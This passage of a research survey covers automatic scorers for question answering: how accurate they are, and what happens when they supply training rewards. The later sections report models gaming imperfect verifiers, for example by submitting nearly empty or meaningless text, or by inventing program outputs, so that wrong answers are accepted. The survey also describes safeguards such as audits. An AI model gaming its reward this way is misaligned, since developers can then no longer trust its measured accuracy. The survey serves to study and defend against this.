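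The first test used six models that select answer sentences for TREC-QA and WikiQA questions. On the TREC-QA test set, the error in accuracy was 3.4 points and tau was 1. On WikiQA, the error was 7.9 points and tau was 0.889, which was below 1 only because of ties, as AVA did not reverse any pair of models. The errors in mean average precision and mean reciprocal rank, which measure the full ranked list of sentences, were 2.0 to 4.1 points on TREC-QA and 8.1 to 9.5 on WikiQA.

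The WikiQA results show the compression that the formula predicts. Human judgments put the six models' accuracy between 56.3% and 84.4%, but AVA's estimates range only from 62.5% to 78.1%. They were too high for the weakest model and too low for the other five.

These tests appear to be very small, though Vu and Moschitti do not give the number of questions. All the WikiQA accuracies are multiples of 1/11 on the development set and 1/32 on the test set, and the TREC-QA accuracies are multiples of 1/46 and 1/52, so the sets probably had 11, 32, 46 and 52 questions. One WikiQA test question would then be worth 3.1 points, which is also the gap between the two best models.

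On both development sets, AVA's accuracy estimates exactly matched those from human marking for all six models. With a single threshold, AVA's errors would have to cancel out for all six models at once, which seems unlikely on 46 questions. The researchers may have fitted a separate threshold for each model, in which case people would need to mark a new system's answers before AVA could estimate its accuracy.

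### Eight industrial systems

The second test is larger and more realistic. It used 1,340 questions from the web and eight complete question-answering systems with different search engines, data, filters and ranking models. Vu and Moschitti kept 20% of the questions for development and tested on the other 1,070 or so. The root mean square error was 3.5 points and tau was 0.643.

| System | People | AVA | Difference in points |
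|---|---|---|---|
| System 4 | 39.3% | 35.5% | −3.8 |
| System 6 | 36.5% | 32.1% | −4.4 |
| System 5 | 35.6% | 31.9% | −3.7 |
| System 8 | 33.6% | 35.7% | +2.1 |
| System 2 | 32.4% | 28.9% | −3.5 |
| System 3 | 26.0% | 23.5% | −2.5 |
| System 7 | 24.9% | 30.1% | +5.2 |
| System 1 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 0.0 |

AVA and human judges rank the same four systems highest, and Vu and Moschitti conclude that AVA can select the best three or four systems. But AVA ranks System 8 first, while the judges rank it fourth. A developer who deployed AVA's first choice would get a system 5.7 points less accurate than the best one. AVA scores System 8 only 0.2 points above System 4, a difference of about two questions, so a careful developer would treat them as tied.

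Vu and Moschitti attribute the lower rank correlation to the systems' similar accuracies. That explains part of it, but the errors also have a pattern. A tau of 0.643 means that AVA orders 23 of the 28 pairs of systems correctly and reverses 5. All five reversed pairs include System 7 or System 8, the only two systems that AVA overrates. It also overrated only these two on the separate development questions, by 2.2 and 3.6 points. AVA probably has different error rates on their answers than on the other systems' answers, and no single threshold or shared correction can fix that.

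### BEM's estimates on SQuAD

BEM's estimates with all the references are much closer to people's. Bulian and colleagues calculated the margins in the table by repeatedly resampling the data.

| System | People | BEM | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 83.3% ± 0.4 | 84.6% ± 0.4 | 71.6% ± 0.4 |
| XLNet | 96.7% ± 0.2 | 96.0% ± 0.2 | 88.6% ± 0.3 |
| Luke | 96.8% ± 0.2 | 97.0% ± 0.2 | 89.8% ± 0.3 |

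Across the three systems, the root mean square error is 0.9 points for BEM, 2.3 for token F1 and 9.1 for exact match. BEM's task is easier than AVA's because 72% to 90% of these answers match a reference exactly, which keeps the possible error small.

BEM still overstates the difference between the two best systems. Luke leads XLNet by 0.1 points under human judgment, too little to tell them apart, but by 1.0 point under BEM scores, which on their own would make the lead look real. An average error below one point is small, but it can still matter when leading systems differ by so little.

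### Ranking confidence measures

Researchers also use automatic verdicts to evaluate measures of a model's confidence. These measures give each answer a score that should be high when the answer is likely to be right, so that an application can withhold doubtful answers. Researchers usually test them with AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Computing AUROC requires a correctness verdict for every answer.

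In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Of these, 61 used automated judges, and only 14 of the 61 (23%) had checked the judge against human judgments.

Ilia and Aziz then measured how much the judges' errors matter. Four small Llama and Qwen models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. A person marked every answer, and a second person also marked the answers for two of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Automated judges, ranging from exact match to GPT-5.4-mini, graded the same answers. They ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC, first with the human marks and then with each judge's verdicts. They grouped the judges by classification F1 as good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) or bad (below 0.3).

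The scores of the best confidence measures generally fell most. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the best measure was asking the model how confident it was, which had an AUROC of 0.92 under the human marks. It lost an average of 0.11 with good judges and 0.22 with medium ones. The worst measure, at 0.69, lost 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, bad judges almost reversed the ranking. The best of the seven measures fell to an average rank of 6.3, while the worst rose to 1.3.

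Some of this is the same compression that affects accuracy. Suppose a judge's errors have nothing to do with confidence. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are right and v the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{judge}} - 0.5 = (u+v-1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{people}} - 0.5)$$

For the scorer with rates of 0.92 and 0.10 and a system that is right 80% of the time, u is 0.97 and v is 0.74, so the factor is 0.71. An AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.80, while one of 0.55 falls only to 0.54 because it is already close to chance.

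Compression alone would leave the ranking intact. The order changes because a judge's errors are often related to confidence, and differently for each measure. If a judge rejects correct answers, the errors lower the score of a measure that gave those answers high confidence and raise the score of one that gave them low confidence.

Classification F1 reflects how many errors a judge makes but not where they fall on the confidence scale, so it only roughly predicts how much they distort the rankings. Even judges with a classification F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 produced noticeably different rankings. Good judges are still much safer than bad ones. Across the twelve combinations, the best measure had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 with good judges, and between 1.2 and 6.4 with bad ones.

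With only 100 answers per combination, small differences between the measures are uncertain, although resampling the questions gave similar patterns. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking a judge on the comparison it will be used for. Here that means ranking the confidence measures using human marks on a small sample and seeing whether the judge's marks give the same order.

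## Training question-answering systems on a scorer's verdicts

Developers can also train a question-answering system on a scorer's verdicts. They have used scorers to label existing text, to select or weight a system's own answers during training, and to reward a system in reinforcement learning. The risk that training will exploit the scorer's errors increases in that order. Existing text was written before it was scored, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the system's answers so that the scorer accepts more of them, whether or not they are right.

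### Labelling web sentences

Krishnamurthy, Vu and Moschitti (2021), in *Reference-based Weak Supervision for Answer Sentence Selection using Web Data*, used AVA to label training data for answer sentence selection. Their method needs only a question q and a reference answer r:

1. A search engine retrieves 1,000 documents for q from an index of more than 100 million web pages. They typically yield about 10,000 sentences.
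2. A ranking model picks the 25 most promising sentences.
3. AVA compares each sentence t with r and gives it a score.
4. Sentences that score at least 0.9 get the label "correct", and the rest get "incorrect".

The answer selector then trains on q, t and the label, but not r, so it can later answer questions that have no reference. AVA, which had been trained on human marks for 245 questions, labelled answers to 84,089 others. This gave 2.1 million labelled pairs, of which 69,945 (3.3%) were positive.

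Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared these labels with a set derived from the human annotations in Natural Questions. They trained each selector on one or both sets, then on the benchmark's training data. The table shows the share of test questions for which the selector's top-ranked sentence was correct.

| Network and benchmark | Natural Questions labels | AVA's labels | AVA's first, then Natural Questions | Natural Questions first, then AVA's |
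|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base, WikiQA | 85.2% | 71.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Electra-Base, WikiQA | 83.1% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa-Large, WikiQA | 89.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| Electra-Large, WikiQA | 87.2% | 84.4% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| RoBERTa-Base, TREC-QA | 88.2% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| Electra-Base, TREC-QA | 88.2% | 83.8% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large, TREC-QA | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
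| Electra-Large, TREC-QA | 94.1% | 89.7% | 92.6% | 95.6% |

Training on AVA's labels alone always gave worse results. Adding them to the other labels raised scores by an average of 0.5 points when they were used first and 1.4 points when they were used second. The test sets are small, with about 240 questions in WikiQA and 68 in TREC-QA. The 90.1% on WikiQA was a record at the time, but it amounts to two more right answers than the same network gave without AVA's labels. The gains are still of some interest, because adding 27,000 more questions from Natural Questions had made almost no difference.

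A false acceptance does limited damage to a selector's training because it adds one wrong label to the data, and the selector can't generate new sentences that exploit the same mistake.

### Selecting and weighting generated answers

*Learning Answer Generation using Supervision from Automatic Question Answering Evaluators* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a system that generates its answers. The generator, T5-Large, takes a question and five retrieved sentences and generates a new sentence as the answer. Training it normally requires people to write example answers, which costs much more than having them mark existing ones.

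Their scorer, GAVA, extends AVA to generated answers. Like SQuArE, it reads up to five right and wrong references in one input. On generated answers, its correlation with human marks was slightly higher than AVA's: 0.690 against 0.678 for WikiQA questions, and 0.671 against 0.647 for TREC-QA. Gabburo and colleagues used its scores in three ways:

- **Static augmentation.** The generator writes several answers to each training question. Those that score at least 0.9 become extra target answers for it to imitate.
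- **Dynamic augmentation.** The same process runs again before each pass through the data, using the improved generator. The highest-scoring answer becomes the target, and the next five become the input.
- **Loss weighting.** The target stays the same, but training multiplies the loss by 1 − s, where s is GAVA's score for the generator's current answer. A score of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1, and a score of 0.2 gives 0.8, so training concentrates on questions the generator seems to get wrong.

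With augmentation, a false acceptance trains the generator on a wrong answer, whereas with loss weighting it only reduces how much the generator trains on that question.

Five online workers judged every test answer with a reference in view.

| Training | WQA, people | WQA, GAVA | MS MARCO, people | MS MARCO, GAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.5% | 0.409 | 77.5% | 0.770 |
| Static augmentation | 86.8% | 0.498 | 87.7% | 0.869 |
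| Dynamic augmentation | 76.9% | 0.439 | 84.3% | 0.855 |
| Loss weighting | 79.6% | 0.527 | 79.4% | 0.784 |

These gains are large, and GAVA's errors can't explain them because they come from human judgements. GAVA scores would have measured them poorly. On WQA, loss weighting got the highest GAVA score, although human judges put it seven points behind static augmentation. On Amazon's private voice-assistant questions, static augmentation raised human-judged accuracy by 8.6% but lowered the GAVA score by 1.5%.

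Raising the threshold for static augmentation from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased accuracy from 84.6% to 87.7%, even though it cut the extra MS MARCO examples from 91,348 to 69,557. Gabburo and colleagues proposed using GAVA as the reward in reinforcement learning as a next step.

### Verdicts as rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question, and a verifier compares each with the reference. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compares each reward $v_i$ with the others in its group:

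$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{sd}(v)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each accepted answer and −0.58 for each rejected one. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, training reinforces it as much as the right one.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers for mathematics, first on a fixed set of 8,000 answers and then to provide rewards in training. GPT-4o labelled the fixed set, and a check of its labels against those of two people gave a kappa of 0.93.

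Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, with precision of about 99% or more, but they rejected right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference was π/4. On answers from a strong reasoning model, the simplest of three rule sets rejected 14% of the right answers, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On general science questions, the three rejected between 42% and 65% of the right answers. The share rejected also rose with the strength of the model that wrote the answers.

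Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrid verifiers, in which a language model rechecks every answer the rules reject, and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, precision and recall are for these rechecks on the fixed set, and accuracy is the trained model's best average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training | Exploited in training? |
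|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0% | no |
| Rules, then a general 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% | no |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% | yes |
| Rules, then general-verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0% | no |

The general model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. Fine-tuning made it a better classifier on the fixed set but a worse reward. After about 450 steps, Qwen2.5-7B was submitting nearly empty or meaningless text that the fine-tuned verifier accepted. The reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply, and training collapsed. The fine-tuned verifier failed in the same way on science questions. Accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond test was 36.4% before training, 35.9% after training with this verifier, and 41.4% after training with rules alone.

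Huang and colleagues tested the general model on 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers, and it accepted more than a fifth of the answers of some kinds. They suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to discover these faults during training, so a stronger system might exploit the same verifier.

Rule-based scoring may also be a poor reward for factual questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It compared three rewards, and exact match alone gave the worst results in all three runs, even when the final test was exact match. The paper attributes this to small models rarely earning the reward.

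### How a rare false acceptance takes over

The answers in a fixed test set are not adapted to the scorer, but training a question-answering system on the scorer's verdicts moves the system's answers towards whatever the scorer accepts. That includes kinds of wrong answer that were too rare in the test set to affect the scorer's results.

Suppose 60% of a system's answers are right, 39.9% are ordinary errors and 0.1% are odd errors of one kind. The scorer accepts 90% of the right answers, 5% of the ordinary errors and all of the odd ones. It agrees with people on 91.9% of answers, and rejecting all the odd errors would raise this only to 92.0%. A test set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no odd errors.

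Now suppose that the system trains in rounds. In each round the developer keeps the accepted answers, and the system learns to produce the three kinds in the proportions that were kept. The ratio of odd errors to right answers after k rounds is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.6}\left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{k}$$

| Round | Accepted by the scorer | Right | Odd errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.1% | 60.0% | 0.1% |
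| 3 | 90.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 90.1% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 91.0% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 60 | 94.8% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| 80 | 98.8% | 11.6% | 88.4% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The first three rounds work very well. After that, the acceptance rate keeps rising while accuracy falls almost to zero. The odd errors spread because the scorer accepts them more reliably than right answers. If it also accepted every right answer, the odd errors' share would level off at about 0.2%. The example assumes that false rejections are random. If the scorer rejected only right answers in a certain format, the system could learn to avoid that format.

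Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed both kinds of adaptation in arithmetic, where a program can check every answer. They added deliberate faults to a perfect verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A fault that rejected every answer in English also mostly delayed learning, because a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false acceptances did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted numbers close to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer within about 50 training steps. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and the effect depended on the word. The model kept reasoning soundly with one word and its accuracy levelled off, but with another it began to invent the output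 of computer programs and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

The scorer's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct number produced fewer false acceptances at the start than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that training amplifies false acceptances most when the same kind of wrong answer is accepted on many questions, because all the questions share the same model parameters. Giving each question its own copy of the model removed the effect.

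Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are more optimistic. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, they trained models to write programs while randomly reversing the verdicts on whole groups of answers. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered performance by about one point or less, although the margins of error allow for larger losses. Reversing each group's verdicts with probability p multiplies the average learning signal by 1 − 2p, so at 20% the signal keeps its direction and three-fifths of its strength.

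This explains why random errors are tolerable, but a model's errors are rarely random. When Plesner and colleagues used language models as verifiers, the best test reward was 0.871 with a 30B verifier and 0.704 with a 4B one, compared with 0.900 with real program tests. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made.

### Safeguards

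The most important safeguard is to check correctness with something other than the scorer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that false acceptances can't be detected from the training record alone. The record contains questions, answers and verdicts, and it would be identical if every accepted answer were right, so analysing more of it doesn't help.

They also tested audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is right. A small Qwen model had to replace digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of answers were right. Auditing every accepted answer and training against the errors found raised the share of right answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of accepted answers raised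 it to 95.2%. The test made exploiting the verifier more likely, because 30% of the model's initial training examples were wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

A developer can have people mark a sample of answers at each checkpoint without changing the training method. If 5% of the answers the scorer accepts are wrong, a random sample of 100 accepted answers has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong answer. A developer who measured the scorer only before training would miss errors that appear later, so *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting the scorer's error rates on the system's own answers at the start and end of training.

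The type of verifier matters too. xVerify gives its verdict without reasoning first, and its 3B version accepted at most 1.1% of each main kind of manipulative answer that Huang and colleagues tried. As part of a hybrid reward, it stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a manipulative answer more chances to influence the verdict. This is encouraging for encoder scorers, which also write no reasoning, but one training run with xVerify doesn't show that they would resist manipulation as well.

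Stronger verifiers help in some cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models that graded medical answers against lists of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, performance on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, performance was still improving at the end of training. In mathematics, *CoSineVerifier* (2025) also reports better results from its trained verifiers than from rules. But a more accurate verifier may improve results only slightly. *Checking the Checkers* cites a gain of 0.8 points from replacing Math-Verify with the much more accurate xVerify.

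Developers can also retrain a verifier on the exploits they find. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found inputs that the retrained verifiers accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so developers have to keep retraining the verifier on new exploits as the system changes.

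In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten repaired most of the damage when accuracy had only levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The model also kept producing the pattern that the faulty verifier rewarded, and learned to combine it with right answers.

None of these methods has much evidence behind it yet. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical.
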